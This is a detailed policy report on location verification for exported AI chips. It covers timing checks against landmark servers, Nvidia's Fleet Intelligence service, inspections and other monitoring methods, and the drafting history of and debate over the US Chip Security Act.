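A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, because no signal can make the journey in less than the physical minimum time. Replies can be slow for many reasons, including network congestion and the indirect routes that internet traffic often takes. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 kilometres, through Stockholm and Munich, when the direct distance was about 7,500.

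In the measurements that IAPS cites, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds. That is slightly longer than the round trip between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is. At 100 kilometres per millisecond, a round trip that long gives a maximum distance of 35,600 kilometres. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so the reply doesn't rule out any location.

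Brass and Aarne illustrate the point with a landmark server in Osaka. A chip in Tokyo would reply in about 9.3 milliseconds, which puts it within 933 kilometres of the server and rules out China. North Korea is partly inside that circle, but Brass and Aarne consider its internet connections too poor for a reply that fast. If a smuggler moved the chip to Shanghai, the reply would take about 48.5 milliseconds. The limit would then be 4,848 kilometres, although Shanghai is only about 1,400 kilometres from Osaka. That larger circle would contain most of China, but also Taipei and Manila, where the chip might be legal.

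An owner can also slow the replies on purpose. This doesn't help a smuggler much if a chip must show it is outside China, because the delay only enlarges the circle in which the chip could be. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators treat such a chip as though it might be in a restricted place. In practice, a slow reply should lead to another test, then to questions for the owner or an inspection, because it would be unfair to penalize a customer for a bad connection.

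### Combining several landmark servers

Each timed reply limits the chip's location to a circle around a server, and the chip must lie inside all of the circles. Suppose the chip that answered the Singapore server in 6 milliseconds also answers a server in Kuala Lumpur in 2 milliseconds. It must then be within 200 kilometres of Kuala Lumpur. That rules out Singapore, which is about 300 kilometres away, but not the nearest part of Sumatra, in Indonesia.

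A fast reply from one server limits how far the chip can be from that server, and a slow reply from another server does not change that limit. The verifier therefore needs only one good connection to confirm that a chip is outside China. Distinguishing between permitted countries takes more servers, and distinguishing between buildings may be impossible. If a Malaysian reseller sold chips to an unapproved buyer across town, the chips would probably still pass every timing test.

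The number of servers needed depends on geography. In North America or Western Europe a few would be enough, because China is far away. Near a restricted country the servers have to be much closer to the chips. A reply within 6 milliseconds is enough to show that a chip near Singapore is outside China, but the same reply to a server in Seoul would not be, because the Chinese city of Qingdao is only about 600 kilometres from Seoul. Gdansk, in Poland, is about 100 kilometres from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a chip there would have to answer a local server in less than a millisecond.

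O'Gara and colleagues review more elaborate ways to combine the timings. Some use past measurements from each server to find the most likely position, and one can tolerate a certain share of compromised servers. The verifier can also compare the timings with the messages' route and the chip's internet address. These refinements can narrow the search, but they depend on assumptions about how networks usually behave, whereas the simple circles depend on the speed of light, the servers' clocks and the secrecy of the chip's key.

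### The H100 prototype and the cost of a network

Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the method already works on Nvidia's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says the demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs in Google's data centers. The H100 went on sale before anyone proposed to require location checks, so the prototype is good evidence that at least some existing chips could be checked without new hardware. The rented servers also suggest that a verification network could be built partly from existing servers. The prototype cannot show how often honest customers would fail the test across hundreds of thousands of chips, or how well it would hold up against an owner trying to cheat.

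Cost estimates have risen. In 2024 Brass and Aarne expected that several dozen landmark servers would cover the world, at $1,500 to $3,000 each to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. They estimated that the whole system would cost less than $1 million over several years. A later IAPS estimate, which Transformer cites, is 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Avellar and Grunewald use that range and add less than $1 million to develop the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip.

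Even the highest figure is about 0.5% of the $2.4 billion Nvidia earned from licensed chip sales to China in one quarter of 2026. These estimates exclude the cost of investigating chips that fail a location check, which could be far higher than the cost of the servers if false alarms were common.

### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence does

Nvidia confirmed on 10 December 2025 that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip is in. The announcement came two days after Trump said he would let China buy the H200. According to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), the company had been demonstrating the feature privately for months. An Nvidia official said the software would time a chip's communication with Nvidia's servers and locate chips about as well as other internet-based services can.

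The software is mainly meant to help companies manage large numbers of GPUs. Nvidia presented it as an opt-in service for monitoring power use, temperature and faults, and did not mention smuggling in its announcement. The company said the software could only read data from the chips, not change how they work, and that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, backdoors or kill switches. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Nvidia therefore could not switch off a smuggled chip even if the software found one in China, though the data might help the company work out how the chip got there.

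The finished product, Fleet Intelligence, went on general release in May 2026 (Converge Digest, 2026). It is free for companies that own, operate or rent Nvidia's data center GPUs. The customer installs a small program, the agent, on each server. The agent's code is open source, so anyone can check what it collects. It sends measurements to Nvidia's cloud service, which shows them to the customer on a dashboard.

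Fleet Intelligence also performs attestation daily or on demand, according to Nvidia's launch post. The agent collects measurements of the chip's firmware and settings, signed with credentials stored on the chip. A separate Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware, but not where the chip is.

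Nvidia's *Get inventory report*, a page for programmers, lists the information available for each server, including its country, city and coordinates, its public internet address and its serial numbers. The page doesn't explain how the service determines the location. The method matters for enforcement because a location calculated from timed, signed replies would be hard to fake, while one looked up from an internet address would be easy to fake. Customers also group their servers into "compute zones", such as a data center, but Nvidia's *Inventory* guide shows that these labels come from the customer's configuration of the agent, so a zone named after a site in Malaysia doesn't prove that the servers are there.

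Since version 1.5, customers have been able to download inventory reports digitally signed by Nvidia. Nvidia's *Reports* guide recommends signed reports for regulatory compliance, audits and supply-chain checks. Anyone with Nvidia's public key can confirm that a report came from Fleet Intelligence and that nobody has altered it since, so an official or exporter could check that a customer hadn't edited it. But a signed report will still give the wrong location if the original data was wrong.

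Customers decide whether to install the agent and which servers to enrol, so a smuggler can leave out the diverted ones. A lawful company might still use the service to show a supplier that its chips have not moved. The service could catch smugglers only if enrolment were compulsory, for instance under a sales contract or an export licence, and somebody followed up on chips that never appeared.

The service also supports older chips unevenly. It offers attestation only for Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin, so customers with Hopper chips, including the H200, can monitor them but cannot use Fleet Intelligence to verify their identity. The H100 prototype suggests that Hopper's exclusion from attestation is at least partly a product decision, and Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was looking at options for earlier generations. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes show that version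 1.4 added support for the still older Ampere chips and the Ada Lovelace family. They also record a fault, corrected in version 1.3, that gave duplicate serial numbers for some Blackwell GPUs. Operators can tolerate such errors on a dashboard, but an export inspector might take one as a sign of fraud.

### Inspections, cameras and returned chips

Timing is one of several ways to check on a chip, and the others can work when the chip is switched off. Avellar and Grunewald compare six methods they think the government or industry could introduce within about a year. They judge each by whether it would catch a state-backed buyer, a company that uses shell firms, and a professional smuggling broker. The table gives their ratings for five methods, and the sixth, checking export documents, rates low. They do not rate satellite positioning or shipment trackers, so the assessments in those two rows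 follow from the weaknesses described in this section.

| Method | Main cost | Intrusiveness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based verification | Servers and firmware | Not invasive | High |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors' time and travel | Invasive | High |
| Random return requests | Storage and trained staff near customers | Relatively invasive | High |
| Fixed video cameras | Secure cameras and their installation | Relatively invasive, during setup only | Medium |
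| Video walkthrough | Time of auditors and site staff | Relatively invasive | Medium |
| Satellite positioning | Antennas, and fees for secure signals | Equipment at each site | Low with ordinary GPS |
| Shipment tracker | A device for each shipment | None at the data center | Useful only until someone removes it |

Avellar and Grunewald based their ratings on their own judgment, not tests. Their high rating for timing looks generous if the goal is to find a chip's exact site, since they also describe ways to manipulate the results. It is easier to defend if the goal is only to confirm that a chip is outside China.

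**On-site inspection** gives the most direct evidence. Inspectors compare serial numbers on a sample of chips with the export records and photograph what they find. They can only do this properly if they know which chips should be there. They also have to check that the machines are real, given the dummy servers in the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald advise them to confirm that the equipment works, check the labels for tampering and verify the identity of the people showing them around. The strongest test combines inspection with attestation, where inspectors switch on a chip and have it sign a challenge. Inspections take a lot of staff time, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for risky exports and suspicious results.

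**Video** is cheaper. An inspected company could install fixed cameras, like those nuclear inspectors use to monitor stored material, or an employee could carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives directions. The main danger is that AI can now generate convincing live video of a data center. To make this harder, the auditor can ask the employee to do something unexpected, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code. Fixed cameras can each have a cryptographic identity and be positioned to record any tampering with one another. Even with these precautions, a well-funded smuggler could fill a room with replicas, because the auditor can't physically examine the hardware over video.

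**Random return requests** would have owners send chips to inspectors, instead of the usual practice of inspectors visiting the chips. BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a register and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would check each chip and send it back.

A few requests can reveal a large diversion. If a customer has secretly sold half of its chips, five random requests have a 97% chance of including at least one for a missing chip. If it has sold a tenth, twenty requests have an 88% chance. The burden on customers might be small, because data centers already replace faulty chips. In a study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 0.45% of a group of 1,056 GPUs needed replacing each year.

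A smuggler might retrieve a single chip before the deadline, since a flight from southern China to Malaysia takes only a few hours. Doing so repeatedly would be much riskier, because customs officers might open the parcel at the border. BIS would also need a complete register of owners, which does not exist, and secure storage at its overseas posts. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

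Satellite positioning could become more useful if receivers could confirm that signals are genuine. O'Gara and colleagues mention that Galileo, the European satellite system, has a service for this. A smuggler might still record real signals and replay them, so the site would also need a secure clock, and its antennas would need a view of the sky. O'Gara and colleagues think satellite positioning would be most valuable for data centers close to a restricted country, where location checks based on timing are not precise enough.

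A tracker hidden in a shipment works even while the chips are switched off. But it shows only its own location, and anyone who finds it can leave it behind or send it somewhere else. The smugglers in the Super Micro case allegedly repacked the servers in new boxes, so a tracker in the original packaging would have stayed at the warehouse. Trackers are better for investigating a particular suspect than for routinely checking every customer.

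Avellar and Grunewald would use the methods in layers because each fails in different circumstances. Timing checks would run continuously on every chip that can support them. A missing or doubtful reply would lead to a video check, and an inspector would visit if doubts remained. This approach would also suit BIS, which they think would remain short of resources even with the $450 million the administration has requested for fiscal 2027.

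### Chips that cannot give a reliable answer

Officials would have to rely on documents, trackers or visits until a chip is installed, which can take months if a data center is behind schedule.

Some data centers also keep their chips off the internet for security, so a landmark server cannot reach them. O'Gara and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. A regulator could exempt such sites and inspect them in person, but smugglers would then have a reason to claim the exemption.

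These location checks also depend on the chip's key staying secret. If an owner extracted the key, a computer in Singapore could sign challenges for a chip in China, and the response times would be consistent with a chip in Singapore. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this the main security problem for such checks and think that chips probably need better protection against tampering. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware, which an owner could not copy as easily as a key. Their method recognized GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. The landmark servers need protection too, since an attacker who controls one can report false times. In research that IAPS cites, an attacker who controlled a third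 of the servers could shift a chip's apparent position by about 700 kilometres.

Many older chips have suitable security features, but their owners would have to install new firmware or software before the chips could respond to a challenge. Lawful customers might do so if a supplier or regulator insisted, but smugglers have probably already taken hundreds of thousands of chips to China, and the people who hold those chips have no reason to install the update.

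## May 2025 to March 2026: what the Chip Security Act requires

The Chip Security Act would require location verification for exported AI chips but largely let the Commerce Department choose the method. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a heavily rewritten version in March 2026. The committee gave Commerce more time and more methods to choose from, and it narrowed what a check has to prove. It also addressed a serious weakness in the original, which did not require anyone to report a chip that stopped responding.

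### The sponsors

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act as S. 1705 on 8 May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3447, a week later. Its co-lead is Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The other original House sponsors were Republicans John Moolenaar, Rick Crawford and Darin LaHood and Democrats Raja Krishnamoorthi, Ted Lieu and Josh Gottheimer, for a total of four from each party.

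Cotton had no cosponsors at first, but by the end of February 2026 he had ten, six Republicans and four Democrats, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a page that tracks the bill. One was Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, which has to consider the Senate version.

The Senate and House bills began with almost the same wording. The Senate text, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gives the Secretary of Defense a role in studying further security measures. The House text, which AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) reproduces, assigns that work to Commerce alone.

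### Which exports the original bill covers

The bill defines a covered chip by its export classification number. It includes the two main numbers, 3A090 and 4A090, and two of the related ".z" numbers, 3A001.z and 4A003.z. It also includes any successor number, so Commerce could not shrink the bill's reach just by renumbering its list. Some covered products are not meant for data centers, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games that is fast enough to fall under 3A090.

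The original bill exempts no country. A shipment to London, where few people worry about chips going missing, would need the same location check as one to Kuala Lumpur. The rule would also apply when a chip moves between foreign countries or passes to a new user within one. It would not apply to sales within the United States, so it would miss some purchases like those in the Gatekeeper case. Chips already abroad would fall outside the rule until somebody sold or moved them.

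### The 180-day rule

The central clause gives the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require that every covered chip be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before export.

The bill defines a chip security mechanism very broadly, as any software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism. That definition alone might include a padlock, but the bill also requires that the mechanism verify location and that the exporter fit it to the product before export. Firmware that answers a landmark server would easily meet these requirements. It would be hard to argue that an inspection in Malaysia six months later does.

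Commerce would also have to use techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law, so it could not require chipmakers to adopt technology that did not exist by then. It could probably still require delay-based location verification, since the prototype on Nvidia's H100 suggests that the method was feasible before the bill was introduced.

The bill is an instruction to the Secretary of Commerce and names no manufacturer, although several summaries describe it as a requirement on chip manufacturers. The company that exports a server is often a server builder like Super Micro or Dell, which could not write the necessary firmware for an Nvidia chip. In practice, the chip's designer would have to write it, because nobody could lawfully export the chip without that firmware.

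### The duty to report diversion

Within the same 180 days, Commerce would have to impose a reporting duty on anyone with a licence or other authorization to export covered chips. The holder would have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promptly on obtaining "credible information" of any of three things:

- the chip is somewhere other than the location in the licence application;
- somebody has diverted it to a user other than the one in the application;
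- somebody has tampered with it or tried to, for example by disabling or faking the location check.

This clause is weaker than it looks because it does not define "credible information". A chip's failure to reply may not count as information about its location, so an exporter could wait for more definite evidence before reporting. A seller who asked few questions would also have little to report, a problem BIS already faces with its rules on what a seller "knows".

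The duty also depends heavily on licence applications. When the sponsors introduced the bill, most buyers in Malaysia could receive advanced chips without a licence, so there was often no application to check the chip's location against. BIS closed much of that gap in November 2026 by requiring licences for Malaysia and four other countries.

### Further mechanisms and yearly reviews

The location check was meant to be a first step. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to complete a study of what other features exported chips should have and report the results to the two committees that oversee export controls. The study would have to examine ways to prevent tampering and ways to verify workloads, which means finding out what kind of computing a chip is doing. Workload verification is the only item on the list that directly concerns remote access. It could, for instance, help reveal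 that a customer was training a large model on chips it had said were for something else.

Commerce would also have to study methods of changing how a chip works after someone has acquired it illegally. These include what most people call a kill switch, though the bill does not use the term. For each method, the department would have to estimate the cost, the effect on performance, the risk of creating new security holes, and what an adversary would have to spend to defeat it at scale. Scale matters because a workaround that costs $10,000 per chip might not be worth using on a chip that sells for $30,000, while one that costs $10,000 in total would be.

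If Commerce found any of these mechanisms appropriate, it would have to require them within two years of finishing the study. The requirement could therefore take effect as late as three years after enactment. A reluctant administration could end the process by finding none of them appropriate.

Commerce would then review newly developed mechanisms within two years of enactment and annually for three years after that. Each review would include advice on whether chips with good security could go to more countries under looser rules. The bill's opening statement of purpose, which is not binding, also offers partners larger and faster shipments. Sen. Tom Cotton's office likewise presented the bill as a way to expand access to American technology safely. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which analyses the committee's version, predicts more licence denials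 in the nearer term.

### Enforcement powers and confidentiality

The original bill allows but does not require Commerce to verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, in whatever manner it thinks appropriate. Commerce may also keep a record of covered chips, with each one's location and current user, and require licence holders to supply the information for it.

Such a record would fill the gap that Avellar and Grunewald identified in the government's data on where chips are now, but the bill does not require Commerce to create it. It also does not specify who would run the landmark servers or receive the chips' replies. Nvidia could hold all the location data and pass it on only when officials asked, or BIS could collect it directly.

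Under the only privacy clause, Commerce must "prioritize confidentiality" when it requires the later mechanisms. The clause does not cover the initial location check or the central record, which would contain the most sensitive commercial information. However, existing export law restricts what BIS may disclose about licences.

The bill creates no new penalties. Anyone who broke the new rules would face the existing penalties for export violations. The Congressional Budget Office expects very few additional people or companies to incur them.

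### The July 2025 draft

The bill's supporters in the House were revising it within two months. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, is a proposed substitute for the whole text. ("ANS" stands for "amendment in the nature of a substitute".) It changes "outfitted with" to "secured by", which sounds minor but allows for measures that are not part of the chip. It then lists the kinds of mechanism that could count:

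- **Inspections.** Somebody periodically audits or counts the chips at their approved destination.
- **Company certifications.** A company with its headquarters in the United States, or its subsidiary, periodically confirms that all its chips are accounted for. Commerce must be satisfied that the company has continuous and secure control of them.
- **Timed signals.** The chip answers a trusted landmark server by means of secure software or firmware.
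- **Other methods.** Commerce may accept anything else that verifies location with "significant confidence".

The certification option would suit an American cloud company with its own data center in Malaysia. It would not have helped the firms in the largest smuggling allegations, because neither Company-1 nor Megaspeed was American. (The Congressional Budget Office calls these statements "legal attestations". They have nothing to do with the cryptographic attestation by which a chip proves its identity.)

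The draft also protects the industry. It would cover only products marketed for AI data centers, which would spare gaming cards. A factory that makes chips to another company's design, as TSMC does for Nvidia, would have no duties. The draft includes a statement that nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing, or a location mechanism built into the hardware, but that statement does not forbid Commerce from requiring them under its other powers.

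Under the bill, Commerce would assess each year how well foreign AI chips compete with American ones, and could extend American export rules to foreign-made chips. If that failed and foreign chips were still undermining the bill's goals, Commerce could waive any of the bill's requirements after giving Congress seven days' notice. The waiver is presumably there because tracking Nvidia's chips makes no sense if customers can buy untracked ones elsewhere.

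The draft contains at least one inconsistency. It gives Commerce two years to finish the study of further mechanisms, but the report on the results is still due after one year.

Later that summer, Huizenga prepared the bill as an amendment to that year's defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*), but the amendment did not become law.

### The committee vote of 26 March 2026

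The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment. The Congress Docket's *Various Measures* (2026) lists a 42 to 0 vote for a substitute text. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote that afternoon, perhaps because members voted aloud before holding a recorded vote. Rep. Bill Huizenga said in his office's press release, *UNANIMOUS*, that the bill had benefited from the administration's technical help and from industry feedback.

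Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that if the United States was going to export advanced chips, it needed confidence that the Chinese military would not get them. The new text follows that purpose closely. Commerce would have to require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern", as far as practicable. The original text simply required verification of location.

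The new standard is easier to meet and suits delay-based checks, which can show that a chip is outside China more easily than they can confirm its exact site. But a mechanism could meet the standard without detecting a sale to an unapproved buyer in the same country.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a critic with no legal training, quotes the main clauses and compares them with the original. The table shows the two versions side by side.

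| | As introduced, May 2025 | As approved in committee, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What a check must show | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern |
| Methods | A mechanism fitted to the product before export | About four options, including inspections, company certifications and timed signals |
| Deadline for requiring checks | 180 days | One year |
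| What leads to a report to BIS | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | A check that fails to rule out illegal diversion, including through tampering |
| Deadline for the reporting rule | 180 days | One year |
| Study of further mechanisms | Due in one year | Due in two years |
| Mechanisms the study supports | Commerce must require them within two years | Commerce may require them within two years |
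| Government record of locations and users | Optional | Optional |

The wording of the inspection option is unchanged from the July draft. Rehman objects mainly to the word "periodic", which does not require random or short-notice visits. An owner who knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did.

Rehman assumes that pressure from the chip industry produced the longer deadlines, and Huizenga's mention of industry feedback makes that plausible. But the one-year deadline was already in the July 2025 draft, eight months before the Semiconductor Industry Association publicly opposed the bill, so any such pressure must have come earlier and in private.

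Under the committee's text, mechanisms that go beyond a basic check might not arrive until four years after enactment. The change from "must" to "may" probably matters less than the extra year, because Commerce could already avoid acting under the original text by finding that no mechanism was appropriate.

Commerce would have to consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy on the main requirement. It would also have to consult the public before issuing the reporting rule, which BIS does not normally have to do.

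It is unclear whether the July draft's exemptions survived in the committee's version. Neither Rehman nor the Congressional Budget Office mentions the limit to data center products, the language on kill switches or the waiver when discussing that version.

The budget office's estimate gives a rough idea of how much of the work Congress expected BIS to do. It estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees to write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. They would cost $240,000 each a year, or $12 million in total through 2031. The estimate does not include running landmark servers or sending inspectors around the world, so the budget office apparently expects companies to carry out the checks and hold most of the routine data. It also notes that companies that make, sell or transfer AI chips without needing a licence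 would have a new duty to give Commerce information on request.

A later version followed the committee's. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes the negotiated defense bill of December 2026, which has its own measures on China's access to AI chips.

### Why it is not a GPS requirement

Neither the introduced text of the Chip Security Act nor the July draft mentions GPS or satellites, though people often describe the bill as a plan to put GPS trackers in chips. GPS is only one way to verify a chip's location, and Semiconductor Engineering lists GPS built into a chip separately from ping-based checks.

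Some of the confusion comes from shorthand. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) refers to "geotracking requirements", then explains that inspections, company attestations or ping-based signals could satisfy them. PolicyRisk's summary refers to "built-in" location verification, which is a fair reading of the original phrase "outfitted with" but not of a text that accepts inspections.

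Commerce could in theory approve satellite positioning under the July draft's option for other methods, though that would be an odd choice given the weaknesses of ordinary GPS. Under the committee's text, a chip might comply without sending any signal if an inspector counted it periodically.

The difference also affects privacy. The term "GPS tracker" suggests a device that continuously reports its exact position. A timed reply gives a much less precise location, and an inspection shows only where a chip was on one day.

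### A shipment of 1,000 servers to Malaysia

Suppose the committee's text has become law, Commerce has written its rules, and an American server builder sells 1,000 servers to a data center company in Malaysia. Each server holds eight Nvidia chips, so the shipment contains 8,000.

**Before export**, the builder confirms that the servers fall under a covered classification number, which they almost certainly do. It applies for a licence, unless the buyer's American ownership makes one unnecessary. Either way, it must arrange a mechanism that Commerce accepts. If the mechanism is a timed signal, the chips need firmware that can sign a challenge, and the buyer must agree to keep them connected to a landmark server. If it is an inspection, the builder needs a list of serial numbers and a contractual right to send an inspector into the building. A Malaysian-owned buyer could not rely on its own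 certification if Commerce adopted the July draft's conditions.

**After delivery**, the checks begin. As long as they show the chips have not gone to a destination of concern, the builder has nothing to report under the new clause. It might still have to answer Commerce's questions, particularly if the department chose to keep a central record. The mechanism requirement would also apply if the Malaysian company later sold 200 of the servers to another company in Malaysia.

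**Then 50 servers stop responding.** The cause may be innocent, such as a failed network switch or a rack down for repairs. Under the original bill, the builder could wait, arguing that it had no credible information of diversion. Under the committee's text, the lack of response itself matters, because the mechanism has failed to confirm that the servers are not in a place like China. The bill would require Commerce's rule to allow a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism, but it lets Commerce decide how long that is.

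Say Commerce allows 30 days. The data center replaces the switch and 35 servers respond again. An engineer finds five more in a storeroom, plugs them in, and they respond too. The last ten still don't respond, so a report on those ten servers and their 80 chips must go to BIS. Commerce's rule would determine whether the builder, Nvidia or the Malaysian company has to file it.

If Commerce had accepted yearly inspections instead, nobody would notice the 50 servers go offline, because nobody would be monitoring them. If all 50 had been moved to China, an inspector who checked 50 of the 1,000 servers at random would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one missing, but might not visit for another eleven months.

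The reporting clause does not require BIS to take any specific action after it receives a report. BIS could ask for photographs, send an officer to the site or refuse the buyer's next licence, but it could also leave the report in a queue while the builder shipped the next 1,000 servers.

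## 2025 and 2026: the arguments for and against a tracking mandate

Both sides say they want to stop smuggling, but they disagree about whether chipmakers can meet the Chip Security Act's requirements, whether those requirements would make chips less secure, whether foreign customers would accept them, and whether the cost and loss of privacy are reasonable. The opponents include much of the technology industry, but they failed to keep the act out of the negotiated defense bill, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

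### Who supports the bill

The bill's most vocal supporters in Congress are politicians who want a harder line on China, such as Republicans Tom Cotton and John Moolenaar and Democrat Elizabeth Warren. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) summarizes their argument that China has repeatedly smuggled American chips to power its companies' AI models and that the bill would make this harder. In a March 2026 letter, Senator Cotton's office conceded that "no tool is foolproof" but argued that the tricks used in past smuggling cases called for more modern enforcement.

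Some conservative policy groups also support tracking chips. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, written for the Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) complained that Americans can follow a pizza to their door but lose sight of their most strategically important technology. American Compass and Heritage Action, the foundation's lobbying arm, are among the groups that back the Chip Security Act and two related bills, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

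The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which both lobby on AI safety, also support the bill. The fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues, much as the hawks do, that American chips help China's military and its surveillance of ethnic minorities, and that the supply of chips largely determines who leads in AI. Neither group sells chips or tracking services, so neither has an obvious financial stake.

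The AI company Anthropic has a commercial interest in the three bills, because its Chinese competitors would struggle more with fewer chips. In September 2026, Anthropic quit the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, over ITI's efforts to stop them.

Among the bill's supporters, companies that sell tracking have the most direct interest. On 18 June 2026 six of them, including GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, wrote to congressional leaders in favour of it. According to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, they called the requirements "technically feasible" and "strategically necessary", and predicted more sales and faster export approvals for chipmakers. NBC News notes that the six companies would probably benefit too. GeoComply usually checks that customers of streaming and betting services are in places where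 those services may operate. It might gain little from the bill if Nvidia ran its own landmark servers, or if the Commerce Department relied mostly on inspections.

### Who opposes it

The main opponents are trade associations. The Semiconductor Industry Association represents chip companies such as Nvidia and its rival AMD. ITI has 80 members, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. TechNet, another technology lobby, also opposes the bill.

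Their members have an interest in foreign sales. Flynn (2026), in *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, told the Senate Banking Committee on behalf of ITI that customers outside the United States accounted for about three-quarters of the American chip industry's sales in 2023. A chipmaker also earns the same from a chip that ends up in China illegally as from one that stays in Malaysia. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable" (quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*). That is harsh, since a smuggling scandal can also drive away a company's customers and expose it to prosecution. But a company that looks hard for diverted chips does risk finding that some of its revenue was illegal.

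Nvidia has mostly let its trade associations respond to the bill, while publicly arguing against kill switches itself. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington nonprofit that runs a coalition of security companies, has made the most detailed security case against the bill.

### What the White House said in July 2025

Two months after the bill appeared, the Trump administration published a plan that supporters could cite. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended that the government "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" to ensure that advanced chips are not in countries of concern, in a passage quoted by Transformer. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, later confirmed that this work was under way, according to the action fund.

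Supporters often cite the passage as an endorsement, but it is a weak one, because the government can explore a feature without requiring anyone to use it. However, the plan's aim of showing that chips are not in certain countries is close to the standard the House Foreign Affairs Committee adopted in March 2026 after receiving technical help from the administration.

Interconnect's *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan* points out that the plan lacks restrictions on cloud services. BIS did not restrict remote access until November 2026.

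The administration's chip sales made it less clear how strongly it supported tracking. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, told Transformer in 2025 that location verification is only worth having if the government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that this might not last. The later H200 licences partly confirmed that concern. But Blackwell chips remained off limits, and the new rules on remote access suggest that officials still cared about restricting access to at least the best chips.

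### Can chipmakers do it?

The best-known objection comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). In early March, the association's president, John Neuffer, said the group could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms".

Neuffer's objection to "on-chip" mechanisms fits the bill as Cotton introduced it but not the later versions, because counting chips in a data center is clearly feasible and is not an on-chip mechanism. The House draft had allowed for inspections since July 2025, and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper published with an advocacy group in February, listed them among exporters' options. But Commerce would decide which methods count, and if it accepted only timed signals, Neuffer's objection would apply in full.

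The industry's argument about scale is stronger. In July 2025 several trade associations, including the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, asked the House committee for a full review of feasibility and standards before Congress legislated. They wanted proof that the technology works at "a global deployment scale". The action fund calls this a Catch-22, since nobody can deploy a system globally to prove that it is ready for global deployment. That is a fair reply to the demand as worded, but a trial is still needed. A prototype on H100 chips shows that the method can work, but neither side offers results from a large test, on say 50,000 chips in ordinary commercial data centers, that would show how often honest customers fail the check.

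Critics also objected to the deadline. The original bill gave Commerce 180 days, while chipmakers typically need two to three years for a major design change. But James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group that funds Transformer's publisher, told Transformer that the necessary cryptographic key is already in Nvidia's processors. IAPS estimates that the work could take as little as six months. The committee's version allows a year, which leaves some room if that estimate is too optimistic.

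Representative Bill Foster, the bill's Democratic co-lead in the House and a former particle physicist who has designed chips, has argued from the start that the technology exists. In May 2025 he told Reuters that much of it was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Reuters also reported that Google already tracked the location of AI chips in its own data centers. That is evidence that tracking works at scale, but it does not show that tracking works when a chip's owner wants to hide its location.

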